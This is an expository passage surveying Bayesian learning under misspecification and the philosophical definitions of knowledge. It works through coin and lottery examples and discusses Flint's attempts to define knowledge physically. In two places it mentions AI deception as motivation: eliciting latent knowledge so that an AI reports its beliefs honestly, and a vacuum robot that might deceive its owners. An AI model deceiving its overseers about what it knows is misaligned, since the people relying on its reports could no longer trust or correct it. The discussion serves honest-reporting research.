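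A dogmatic prior can still delay a knowledge seeker for a very long time if the policy it protects keeps supplying new facts. This is consistent with the theorems on the asymptotic optimality of knowledge seekers, which also guarantee eventual success without bounding how long it takes. If the threat turns out to be real, testing it ends the agent's learning for good, but by then the agent has already learned most of what it could by staying with the policy, so it loses little.

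The indifference prior is less of a threat. The symmetry that makes all actions equally rewarding would also lead a knowledge seeker that looks no more than m steps ahead to expect them all to be equally informative. It would have no reason to prefer one action over another, but it would still expect to learn from whichever it chose.

### Hypotheses that no available observation can separate

Suppose one agent gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that emeralds stay green and 0.001 to the hypothesis that they will turn blue after next Tuesday. Another gives each hypothesis 0.5. By Monday, both have seen a million green emeralds, but their weights haven't changed, because both hypotheses predicted every one. Both agents expect any emerald they see on Monday to be green, but the first gives a probability of 0.999 that an emerald will be green on Wednesday, and the second gives 0.5.

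The merging theorem applies to these agents, since each gives weight to both hypotheses, and observing a single emerald on Wednesday will bring their predictions together. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide on Monday whether to buy emeralds. After Wednesday, the same problem arises with hypotheses whose predictions differ from a later date. For decisions about the future, only evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses matters, and a million emeralds may provide none.

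Some hypotheses remain indistinguishable no matter how much evidence the agent gets. In Belot's example, an observer hears the results of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If all six combinations of bias and coin type start with equal weights, the observer starts with 2.585 bits of entropy. The tosses can remove 1 bit, but the other 1.585 bits remain however many tosses the observer hears.

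Statisticians call this *nonidentifiability*. Because of it, Sterkenburg and de Heide study whether an agent's predictions approach the true ones, rather than whether its weights settle on the true hypothesis. Unlike the duplicate copies of coin B in an earlier section, these hypotheses differ about something real, and an agent that could pick up the coin and look at it would learn which was true. So the agent's model class and the actions open to it both affect which of its beliefs will always depend on the prior.

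### When the truth is missing

All these results assume that the truth is in the model class, or at least close to hypotheses with weight. When the truth is not in the class, the class is *misspecified*. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs then end up confined to a set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) describes how the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

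Suppose an agent gives equal weights to A and B, but the coin lands heads with probability 0.7. The true distribution diverges from B's predictions by 0.119 bits per toss and from A's by 0.222, so B is closer. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds on B are about 1,260 to 1. The entropy of the agent's beliefs has fallen from 1 bit to 0.009, so by that measure it has learned almost everything it could. Yet it still gives heads a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.7, and more tosses will not correct this.

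The belief shift is also 0.991 bits. The truth gain is undefined, because the true hypothesis had zero weight before the tosses and still does. An agent that started with 0.9 on A would by now give B odds of 140 to 1. The two agents' beliefs have merged, as the theorem leads one to expect, but on a false hypothesis.

A knowledge seeker in this position also stops investigating the coin and moves on to something else, because it expects to gain only 0.0004 bits from the next toss. Its data contain a warning sign, since a fair coin lands heads at least 70 times in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the class with one another, and B fits the data far better than A.

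When no hypothesis in the model class is true, the agent's beliefs may never converge. Berk found that the final set can contain several hypotheses, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. The lamp from the first section shows how this can happen. The probability of green is 3/4 under one hypothesis and 1/4 under the other, but this time the lamp shows green half the time. Each green light multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by three, and each red light divides them by three. After 10,000 presses, the numbers of green and red lights will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of about 10^48 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. The difference will eventually change sign, and the agent will become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

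In this case, evidence also makes the agent's predictions worse, because no hypothesis in its class predicts as well as the equally weighted mixture it started with. That mixture gave green a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right. Once the agent is nearly certain of either hypothesis, its forecasts diverge from the truth by 0.208 bits per press.

If the agent also chooses its actions, those actions affect which wrong hypothesis fits best. One hypothesis may fit best under the agent's current action but lead it to switch to another, under which a different hypothesis fits best and leads it to switch back. Economists use agents of this kind to model people who act on mistaken beliefs. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out that such an agent's behaviour sometimes never settles.

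### Adding hypotheses later

A designer can try to avoid misspecification by including every computable environment, but no one can build an agent that does this exactly. The designer can instead let the agent add hypotheses as it goes. Standard Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because it can never raise a hypothesis's weight from zero.

One proposal is to reserve some weight for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its weight comes from the catch-all. de Canson argues that agents should have a catch-all whether or not they ever think of anything new, because they shouldn't be certain of any claim about what they haven't observed. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions. An experiment's expected information gain depends on every hypothesis's predictions, so a knowledge seeker with a catch-all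 can't calculate it. The agent has to leave the catch-all out or invent predictions for it.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out several versions of such an "open-minded" agent. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that none of them is guaranteed to learn the truth, even once its class includes the true hypothesis, because the agent may keep receiving false hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already has that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads next time. The new hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, and the true one about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis has only a thousandth of the true one's prior weight, the agent will now favour it by about 1,000 to 1. The next few tosses will probably refute it, but somebody can always propose another.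 Limiting the total prior weight reserved for new hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because a hypothesis tailored to a longer run of tosses can overcome a smaller prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is a *forward-looking* agent. It treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did, so a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting those data. The agent must also draw the weight for new hypotheses from a limited reserve. Once the true hypothesis is in the class, the agent's predictions for the next observation then approach the true ones with probability one, whatever false hypotheses it adds later. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether this extends to predictions about the whole future.

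Ignoring old evidence makes an agent slow to accept a good new hypothesis. Suppose the agent is nearly certain of coin B after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and somebody now suggests that the probability of heads is 0.7. If the agent gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 0.01 and counts the old tosses, its posterior weight is 0.987. A forward-looking agent, which ignores the old tosses, starts the hypothesis at 0.01 and needs about 56 more tosses before it is as probable as B. Ignoring the old tosses protects the agent against hypotheses tailored to the data, but it also wastes the evidence that prompted the better hypothesis.

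Adding a hypothesis also changes how much the agent appears to know. When the forward-looking agent admits the new hypothesis, its entropy rises from 0.009 to 0.090 bits, although it has observed nothing new. The next toss is now worth 0.0016 bits instead of 0.0004, so a knowledge seeker has more reason to return to the coin. The agent was just as ignorant of the coin's true bias before the suggestion, but the entropy of its beliefs did not reflect that. Sterkenburg and de Heide's method specifies how the agent should treat such a suggestion, but not where suggestions come from or when the agent should look for them.

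## Is gaining information the same as gaining knowledge?

The agent that became almost certain that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads was fair lost nearly all of its uncertainty. But few people would say it knew the coin was fair, because the coin was biased. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed definitions of knowledge under which an agent can know only what is true, but they disagree about what else knowledge requires.

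For example, an agent might hold either coin A, which lands heads nine times in ten, or coin B, which is fair, and give each a weight of 1/2. It tosses the coin ten times and gets ten heads. A does this about one time in three and B about one time in a thousand, so the odds on A rise to 357 to 1, which gives A a weight of 0.997. The entropy drop and the belief shift are both 0.972 bits, whichever coin the agent holds. The truth gain is +0.996 bits if the coin is A, but −7.484 bits if it is B. The agent plainly doesn't know that it holds A if the coin is B, and the definitions of knowledge disagree about whether it knows this if the coin is A.

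### Truth in every world the agent can't rule out

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed, roughly, that people know whatever is true in every possible world that they can't rule out. The economist Robert Aumann put a similar idea in terms of sets in 1976. As Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, set it out, the model starts with a set of states, each of which describes the world in full. Each agent has a partition that divides the states into cells, and it can't tell apart two states in the same cell. In state ω, the agent knows an event E if

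Q(ω) ⊆ E

where Q(ω) is the cell that contains ω. In other words, E has to be true in every state that looks the same to the agent as the actual one. The actual state is always in its own cell, so the agent can't know anything false.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, give the example of a driver whose car has a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light always works and is off, the driver knows that the level isn't critical. If the light might be faulty, the driver can't tell plenty of fluid from a critical level with a broken light, and so doesn't know that the level isn't critical, even when there is plenty.

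The agent with the coin is like the second driver. After ten heads, its cell still contains a state in which the coin is A and one in which it is B. The agent knows it has seen ten heads, but it doesn't know the coin is A, even if the coin is A. Another ten thousand heads wouldn't change this, because a fair coin can always land heads again. If the choice were between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, the agent would know which one it had after one toss.

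When the hypotheses are deterministic, an agent gains information and this kind of knowledge together, because it learns only by ruling worlds out. When they are noisy, it can gain either one without the other. For example, an agent that tosses a coin it knows to be fair gains no information about its hypotheses, but it comes to know how the coin landed.

The definition uses no probabilities, so it needs no prior, but it does need a set of states that includes the actual one. If the designer leaves out every state in which the coin is B, the agent's cell contains only A states from the start, and by the formula the agent "knows" that it holds A even when it holds B.

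Aumann used a shared prior to prove that if agents' posteriors for an event H are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Leifer and Duarte's version of the proof, the states where the posteriors are common knowledge form a set C made up of whole cells of each agent's partition. An agent with posterior q gives H probability q in each of its cells within C, so the average over C is also q. That average depends only on the shared prior and on C, so it is the same for every agent. Without a shared prior the proof fails, and two agents that start with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on A can announce their posteriors to each other forever and still disagree.

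### Certainty

In a simple probabilistic definition, an agent knows p if p is true and the agent's posterior for p is 1. When there are countably many worlds and each starts with positive weight, this matches the previous definition, so no number of heads is enough to know that the coin is A. The two definitions can differ when there are uncountably many worlds. For example, an agent that will toss coin A forever assigns probability 1 to its eventually landing tails, although an endless run of heads remains possible. Truth has to be a separate condition because an agent that considers only A is certain it holds A, whichever coin it has. Oddly, an agent that follows Bayes' rule could never lose knowledge under this definition, because the rule never lowers a probability of 1.

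Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a related definition that leaves out the agent's own probabilities. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. A variable is *knowable* if, for every observation the agent could make, the true model of the environment gives some value of the variable a probability of 1. It is *guessable* if, for every such observation, the true model gives a single most likely value, and that value is almost certainly correct.

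Friedl and colleagues prove that guessability is equivalent to knowability, although it sounds weaker. "Almost certainly" here means that the best guess is wrong with probability zero. If the guess were wrong with positive probability after some possible observation, it would be wrong with positive probability overall. So the guess must have probability 1 after every possible observation, which is what knowability means.

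Friedl and colleagues illustrate an honest mistake with two football referees who have to say whether a player is offside. The first has linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, so the answer isn't knowable, and even a referee who understands the situation perfectly will sometimes be wrong. The second has linesmen who are always right, so the answer is knowable, but the referee thinks they have taken bribes and ignores them. Knowability therefore depends on the information available to the agent, and an agent with enough information can still fail to know. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will always guess a knowable variable correctly.

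This removes the agent's prior, but the true model can contain something similar, because the result depends on which facts are matters of chance in that model. Suppose somebody chose between coins A and B by tossing another fair coin. The true model then gives A a probability of 0.997 after ten heads, so the coin's identity isn't knowable. Now suppose nobody chose at random and the coin is always B in the true model. B then has a probability of 1 after every possible observation, so by the definition the coin's identity is knowable before the first toss.

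### High probability and the lottery

People claim to know many things they aren't certain of, so one might drop the requirement of certainty and count an agent as knowing p if p is true and the agent's posterior for p is at least, say, 0.99. The agent that has seen ten heads then knows that it holds A, if it does hold A, and eight heads in a row would have been enough. But an agent that began with a weight of 0.1 on A reaches only 0.975 after ten heads and needs twelve. If the threshold is 0.999, the first agent also needs twelve.

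Lotteries are a problem for any threshold below 1. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. Before the draw, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. By the definition, an agent that has observed nothing already knows of every losing ticket that it will lose. Most people would say a ticket holder doesn't know that their ticket will lose, which is why it can make sense to keep it.

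A probability of 0.999999 is not too low for knowledge. Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning number one time in 10,000, and it reports that ticket 345 won. The reader's probability that 345 won is about 0.9999, which is lower, yet most people would say that the reader now knows which ticket won.

The definition also breaks the natural rule that an agent who knows several things can combine them and know the result. If ticket 345 is going to win, the agent knows of each of the other 999,999 tickets that it will lose. If the agent could combine all of this knowledge, it would know before the draw that 345 will win, even though it gives that a probability of one in a million. Henry Kyburg raised this puzzle for rational belief in 1961 and gave up the rule that beliefs can always be combined. Others have tried to keep the rule and change the threshold account.

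### Stability and normality

Hannes Leitgeb's *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) gives an account of rational belief based on probability that stays high. A proposition is stable if its probability remains above 1/2 when the agent conditions on anything consistent with it that has positive probability. When there are finitely many worlds, a set of worlds with probability below 1 is stable if each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined. An agent may then believe whatever follows from a stable set. Adding the requirement that the belief be true makes this a candidate account of knowledge.

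In the lottery, any set that leaves out a ticket fails the test, because no ticket in the set is more probable than the one left out. The agent therefore can't believe that a given ticket will lose. The agent can also believe any conjunction of its beliefs, because they are all true in every world of a single set. For the coin, A has a weight of 0.997 and B has 0.003, so the agent can believe that it holds A.

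The verdicts depend on how one divides up the worlds, just as the entropy drop depends on whether a designer lists a coin twice. If the ticket holder distinguishes only "my ticket wins" from "my ticket loses", then "my ticket loses" is stable. If the agent's worlds also specify how the next seven tosses will land, no stable set implies that the coin is A, because A's probability is spread over 128 worlds, most of which are each less probable than B. Leitgeb accepts that what is rational to believe depends on how the worlds are divided.

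Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow's *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) is an account of knowledge itself. It rests on the idea that people can know that something very abnormal hasn't happened, provided it hasn't. Put simply, the less probable an answer to a question is on the evidence, the less normal it is. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent can dismiss an answer if the total probability of that answer and all others no more probable than it is less than 0.01. The agent knows p if p is true under every answer the agent can't dismiss and under every answer at least as probable as the actual one.

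The second condition guarantees truth because the actual answer is always as probable as itself, so it is never ruled out. After ten heads, the agent can dismiss B, which has a probability of 0.003. If the coin is A, the agent knows that it is A. If the coin is B, the second condition keeps B as a possibility, so the agent doesn't know which coin it is. Nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose, because all the answers to "which ticket will win?" are equally normal.

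On this account, an agent can also know things about the future. Suppose an agent is about to toss a fair coin 100 times and asks how many heads there will be. If there are going to be 50, it knows now that the number will be between 37 and 63. If there are going to be 30, it knows only that the number will be between 30 and 70. Its probabilities are the same in both cases, and its information gain is zero in both because it hasn't tossed the coin yet. But if the agent asks instead which exact sequence of heads and tails will come up, every answer is equally probable and it can dismiss none of them.

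### Starting from knowledge

Timothy Williamson reverses the order of explanation. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he takes knowledge as basic and doesn't try to define it in other terms. An agent's evidence is everything it knows, K, and the probability of a hypothesis h on that evidence is

P(h | K)

Here P is a prior that measures how plausible things are before any investigation. It isn't anyone's actual opinion, and Williamson gives no formula for it. His theory needs this prior for probabilities but not for knowledge.

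Then everything an agent knows has a probability of 1. If ten heads are enough for the agent to know that it holds A, the probability of A on its evidence is 1 and no entropy remains. The figure of 0.997 is right only if the agent knows how the tosses landed but not which coin it holds. The calculation assumes this, so it can't settle whether the agent knows which coin it holds.

The difference matters most when the agent's record of its history is false. Suppose one of the ten tosses landed tails, but somebody changed the record to show heads. The agent conditions on ten heads and arrives at 0.997 as before. According to Williamson, "ten heads" isn't part of the agent's evidence, because the agent can't know something false. Its evidence may be only that the record shows ten heads, and how strongly this supports A depends on how likely tampering was. An agent in this position can't tell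 what its evidence is. Williamson defends this consequence, but critics find it hard to accept.

All the measures of information gain compare beliefs before and after an observation e. If Williamson is right, treating e as evidence already assumes that the agent knows e, so defining knowledge as accumulated information would be circular.

### Learning for the right reason

Hössjer, Díaz-Pachón and Rao (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Knowledge Acquisition*, start from the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief and come closest to combining it with information theory. They consider a set of possible worlds, one of which is true, and a proposition p that holds in a subset T of them. They compare an agent's probabilities P with those of a completely ignorant person, P₀, who hasn't seen the agent's data. The *active information* is

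I⁺(T) = log [P(T) / P₀(T)]

The agent has *learned* about p if this is positive and p is true, or if it is negative and p is false. Learning is full if the agent assigns probability 1 to a true p or probability 0 to a false p.

When p specifies exactly which world is true, active information is the truth gain measured from the ignorant person's prior. Its averages are again the belief shift and the expected information gain. Only the further condition for knowledge is new.

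That condition is that the agent has learned about p for the right reason, which Hössjer and colleagues interpret as moving closer to the true world. The agent must not rule out the true world. For every distance r, the worlds within r of it must together be at least as probable under P as under P₀, and strictly more probable for at least one r. If the worlds are a plain list with no distances between them, the probability of the true world must have risen. *Full knowledge* is certainty about the true world.

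In the coin example with two worlds, learning that the coin is A and gaining knowledge of it are the same thing. They differ if there is a third coin, C, which lands heads with probability 0.6. Suppose each coin starts with a weight of 1/3, the agent holds C, and it again gets ten heads. Its weights become 0.980 for A, 0.017 for C and 0.003 for B. The agent has learned that the coin favours heads, because the probability it gives this truth has risen from 0.667 to 0.997. But the weight it gives C, the coin it holds, has fallen from 0.333 to 0.017, so it has gained no knowledge. With thresholds of 0.99, both the high-probability definition and Goodman and Salow's imply that this agent does know that the coin favours heads.

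Knowledge can also grow while confidence in p falls, as an example in the paper shows. A teacher asks a child ten questions, each with two possible answers, to test p, the proposition that the child can be expected to score well. The child may be guessing (with a 0.5 chance of getting each question right), able to add (0.8), or getting help (also 0.8), and the teacher gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If the child gets nine right, the teacher's probability for p rises from 0.667 to 0.982, but it is split evenly between ability and help, and more questions could never separate the two. If the teacher then learns that nobody helped, the probability of ability rises from 0.491 to 0.965, while that of p drops to 0.965. If the child can in fact add, the teacher is now much closer to the true world but slightly less sure of p. The teacher therefore does not meet Hössjer and colleagues'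 stricter notion of learning, which requires that confidence in a truth never fall from one step to the next.

Hössjer and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know whether an ancestor died during a famine. Radiometric dating puts the death slightly too early but still within the famine. The person correctly concludes, with certainty, that the ancestor died in the famine, but the dating excludes the real date, so by the definition the person doesn't know this. That seems too strict, since someone can get a date slightly wrong and still know roughly when something happened.

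In other cases the condition seems too lenient. The agent's data may include internal experiences, such as the dreams and revelations that Hössjer and colleagues mention. If an agent dreams that the coin is A, trusts the dream and happens to be right, it has moved closer to the true world and so, by this condition, gains knowledge. The condition concerns the agent's final beliefs, while justification usually concerns how the agent reached them. The agent with coin C applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything it saw, so its belief that the coin favours heads was justified in the usual sense, as well as true. Hössjer and colleagues write that justified true belief is generally agreed to be at least sufficient for knowledge, but most philosophers have rejected that claim since 1963, when Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck.

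### The ignorant person's prior

Hössjer and colleagues usually give the ignorant person a uniform prior, and in their basic set-up the agent starts from the same prior. How much the agent has learned depends on that prior. With equal weights on A and B, ten heads from coin A give an active information of 0.996 bits. If the designer lists B twice and again spreads the weight evenly, A starts at 1/3 and the same ten heads give 1.577 bits. All the difficulties of choosing a prior by indifference therefore apply to measuring learning this way.

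The choice matters even more for an agent that starts with unequal weights. If the coin was A, the earlier agent that began with 0.9 on A and got a single tails moved away from the truth, measured from its own prior. Measured from an ignorant person's equal weights, it is still 0.363 bits ahead, entirely because of the prior its designer gave it.

Full learning and full knowledge don't depend on the comparison, because they require a probability of 1 or 0 whatever the ignorant person thinks. Hössjer and colleagues also describe some of their criteria as objective because they depend on the true world. They use active information in a test, in which the agent accepts p if the figure is high enough, and ask how often the test is wrong. Suppose an agent with equal priors tosses its coin ten times and accepts A if its weight ends up above 1/2, which takes at least eight heads. It will wrongly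 accept A 5.5 per cent of the time if the coin is B, and wrongly reject it 7.0 per cent of the time if the coin is A. These error rates are facts about the coins and the test. But an agent that starts with 0.1 on A needs nine heads, which changes the error rates to 1.1 and 26.4 per cent. The rates are therefore objective only once somebody has chosen the prior and the cut-off.

### Too few features

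An agent may be unable to reach full knowledge no matter how much data it has. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that observe the world only through a fixed number of features. Each agent adopts the probabilities that match the observed features and otherwise stay as close as possible to the prior, much as in Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule.

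Suppose a person lives in one of ten cities, six of them in the north, and an agent with a uniform prior can find out only whether the city is northern. If the agent learns that the city is northern, it has full knowledge that the person lives in the north but only partial knowledge of which city they live in. The probability it gives the true city rises from 1/10 to 1/6, and asking the same question again will never raise it further.

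In general, n two-valued features can sort d possible worlds into at most 2ⁿ groups. If n is less than log₂ d, at least two worlds must share a group, and if one of them is the true world, the agent can never be certain of it. Otherwise, some set of n features gives every world its own group. Distinguishing ten cities takes four features, because three give at most eight groups. Belot's observer, who has to work out a coin's bias and type from its tosses, faces six possible worlds. Distinguishing them takes three features, but the tosses reveal only one.

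The theorem follows from simple counting, and its significance depends on whether full knowledge of p requires certainty about the whole world. In the everyday sense, someone with good evidence that a friend lives in the north knows that the friend lives there, even without knowing the city. The result is more troubling when a feature the agent can't learn bears on p itself. In an example from Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, an agent can learn only the first decimal of a number. However accurately it learns that digit, its probability that the second decimal is 5 stays at 0.1.

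They also argue that an agent doesn't gain knowledge of p by learning what another agent believes about p, and that machine learning often does only this, because many systems are trained to reproduce people's beliefs. If one agent gets ten heads from coin B by a fluke and a second agent copies its beliefs, the second also gives A a weight of 0.997. More tosses would correct the first agent, but more copying would only bring the second closer to the first. This is a good reason to be careful with second-hand beliefs, but a general rule that they aren't knowledge would rule out most of what people know, because they learned it from others.

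### What each definition needs

The table includes the measures of information gain for comparison. The last column gives the verdict for an agent that starts with equal weights on A and B, holds A and gets ten heads. The threshold is 0.99 where a definition needs one. For knowability, the verdict also assumes that the coin was chosen at random.

| Definition | Prior | Model class | Truth | Threshold | Does the agent know it holds A? |
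|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop or belief shift | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No verdict (0.972 bits) |
| Truth gain | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | No verdict (+0.996 bits) |
| True in every world not ruled out | Not needed | Needed, as a set of states | Needed | Not needed | No |
| Probability one, and true | Needed | Needed | Needed | Always 1 | No |
| Knowability and guessability | Chances in the true model | Variables in the true model | Needed | Always 1 | No |
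| High probability, and true | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Stably high probability, and true | Needed | Needed, with a division into worlds | Needed | 1/2 | Yes, if the two coins are the only worlds |
| Goodman and Salow | Needed | Needed, with a question | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Williamson | Only for probabilities | Only for probabilities | Needed | Not needed | Left open |
| Hössjer and colleagues, some knowledge | The ignorant person's | Needed, with distances | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
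| Hössjer and colleagues, full knowledge | Only through the posterior | Needed | Needed | Always 1 | No |

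## Can knowledge be defined without reference to an agent's prior?

Every definition in the last section started from an agent's probabilities or from a set of states that someone chose. But people also say that a sea chart or a textbook contains knowledge, and neither has a prior. If physical facts alone determined how much knowledge a chart, a brain or a hard disk contains, that amount would be as objective as the object's mass.

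Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, looked for a definition of knowledge that doesn't refer to an agent's prior in a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). The first, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to a region of the container and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what physical facts would make this true, without taking "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept. The practical worry is a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned more about its owners than anyone intended. Questioning it won't help if it might deceive them, so they would have to find the knowledge by looking inside. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series for an AI alignment newsletter, contrasted this with probability theory. We can use probability theory to work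 out how to build an agent that has knowledge, but knowledge also arises in other ways, since humans aren't ideal Bayesians.

### Resemblance and mutual information

Flint first considers a definition based on resemblance, in which knowledge accumulates in a region if the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a chart does while a sailor draws the coast. The same chart stored in a computer's memory is a counterexample, because its pattern of zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline. A program could turn the pattern back into a picture, but a sufficiently contrived program could turn any pattern into any picture. Chris Leong replied to Flint that we can say what a collection of particles represents only within some "interpretative frame".

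*Mutual information* avoids the problem of encoding. For a region R and its surroundings S, it is

I(R; S) = Σ p(r, s) log [p(r, s) / (p(r) p(s))], summed over every pair of states r and s

Mutual information is the average number of bits that the state of one system reveals about the state of another, and it is zero if the two are independent. By this measure, a computer file counts as knowledge of the coast just as a paper chart does, because any consistent encoding of the coast gives the same figure.

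Flint objects that a rock orbiting the Earth would also count as having knowledge. Light from the Earth alters the rock's surface at the subatomic level, so by this definition the rock is accumulating enormous knowledge of human affairs. One commenter, duck_master, accepted this for the rock described particle by particle, but not for the rock described as a lump of minerals. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that only knowledge of a particular fact can be absent.

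Flint replied that what matters is information a system can act on. A vacuum cleaner that has stored videos of people is less worrying than one with a model of human psychology, even if someone could derive the model from the videos. duck_master then suggested that knowledge is ready for action when its representation is simple enough. But Flint pointed out that notches on a piece of wood recording the Moon's path over many nights, though very simple, are less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics in a complicated file format.

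### How the prior returns

Defining knowledge as mutual information doesn't remove the dependence on the prior. If S is the true hypothesis and R is the next percept, the formula above gives the expected information gain, which changes with the prior.

The same thing happens with physical objects. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find a ball and records which of eight positions it is in. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of them, the record and the ball share 3 bits of information. If it is in the nearest corner nine times out of ten, and equally likely to be in any of the other seven positions the rest of the time, they share 0.75 bits. If it is always in that corner, they share none. Yet when the ball is in the corner, the computer's memory may hold the same charges in all three cases. One could take the probabilities from how often the ball is in each position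 when people load similar containers, but someone would have to decide which containers count as similar.

The result also depends on how one divides up the world. Suppose a disk holds a one-bit message scrambled with a one-bit key. It stores 0 if the message and the key are the same and 1 if they differ. If messages and keys are all equally likely, the disk shares no information with the message. If people instead use one key nine times in ten, it shares 0.531 bits. A region that includes both the disk and the slip of paper with the key on it shares 1 bit in either case.

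This weakens Flint's counterexample as well as the definition. Countless other influences have also marked the rock. Its surface may reveal very little about human affairs if the probability distribution leaves all of these influences uncertain, but a great deal if the distribution fixes them.

Chloe Thompson suggested measuring knowledge without probabilities, as K(x) − K(x|r), where x is a fact, r is the state of the region, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given r. This applies to a single state of the world, so even a dot placed correctly on a map by chance would count as knowledge. The measure could be useful for a whole library but hardly for one dot, because program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Translating between machines could add 100 bits, far more than the roughly 10 bits it takes to locate an object among 1,024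 places.

Thompson soon had doubts about the measure for another reason. K depends on a program's length but not its running time, so the measure does not count the computation needed to extract an answer. Raw sensor readings would score as well as a finished map if a short program could eventually turn the readings into the map.

### Records that nobody has interpreted

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried to exclude the rock by counting only the states of a *digital abstraction layer*. Such a layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. A computer's memory has such a layer, because we can predict what the computer will do from its zeros and ones without tracking individual electrons. Flint then defined knowledge as the mutual information between these groups and the detailed state of the whole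 system.

A commenter pointed out a mathematical problem, and Flint agreed. The detailed state of the whole system already determines the group, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the groups. A disk full of random digits would therefore get the highest score possible for a disk of its size.

Flint's own counterexample is a device that records everything its camera sees. The device accumulates more information than a person who understands what they see but forgets most of it. A model built from the recordings can never have more mutual information with the world than the recordings themselves, and it usually has less because it leaves out detail.

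How much information the model loses depends on the question. Suppose a machine records 100 tosses of a coin that is equally likely to be A or B, and then keeps only the number of heads. The full record shares about 74 bits with the sequence of tosses, and the number of heads shares about 5. But if the question is which coin was tossed, both share the same amount, almost 1 bit, because the order of the tosses doesn't help identify the coin. Narrowing the question in this way removes the loss, but the summary can never share more information than the full record, so mutual information can't explain why someone would prefer the summary.

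### Effectiveness in action

Flint next looked at what knowledge does for whoever has it. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* gives the example of a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. As the computer learns, it commits to one estimate of the satellite's position, which makes it more likely to succeed if the satellite is there and less likely to succeed if it is anywhere else.

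This suggests a test. We run a system in one environment for a while, move it without warning to another, and compare its performance with that of a system that was in the second environment from the start. We repeat this for many similar environments. The more the move harms performance, the more the system had learned about the environment it left. A go-kart that detects a right-hand bend and prepares for it will do badly if the bend suddenly becomes a left-hand one. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will do no worse than usual, even if it carries a data recorder, so the test correctly excludes recordings that the kart doesn't use.

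The counterexample is a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks before the chart affects anyone's actions. Flint finds it strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. Shah's summary includes the same objection, that the definition counts knowledge only if someone uses it. A commenter named Pattern was less troubled, and said the ship had acquired information that was then lost.

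Another commenter found an inconsistency. If the unused chart contains knowledge because someone could have boarded the ship and read it, the unused data recorder should too, because someone could have removed it from the kart and studied it. The commenter suggested defining knowledge relative to a reader, so that a chart contains knowledge of the coast for a navigator to the extent that the navigator can adapt to the coast's shape by looking only at the chart. By this definition, a chart contains more knowledge than 10,000 hours of video from which someone could work out the same coastline, because the navigator can act on the chart sooner. This seems the best of the proposals, but it makes knowledge depend on the reader and their goals. Leong doubted that any definition independent of goals would work well.

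Moving the system has another drawback as a test, because it would count damage as knowledge. A kart that lost a wheel on the first bend would also do worse in its new surroundings than a kart that started there. The test also requires a score for performance and a weighted selection of similar environments. The score acts as a reward function, which a knowledge-seeking agent was supposed to make unnecessary, and the weighted selection acts as a prior.

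### Belief that information causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a physical account of knowledge in the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains, knowledge is belief that information produces. A signal r carries the information that a source s has the property F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

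A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol is 1 given the gauge's reading and k, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source.

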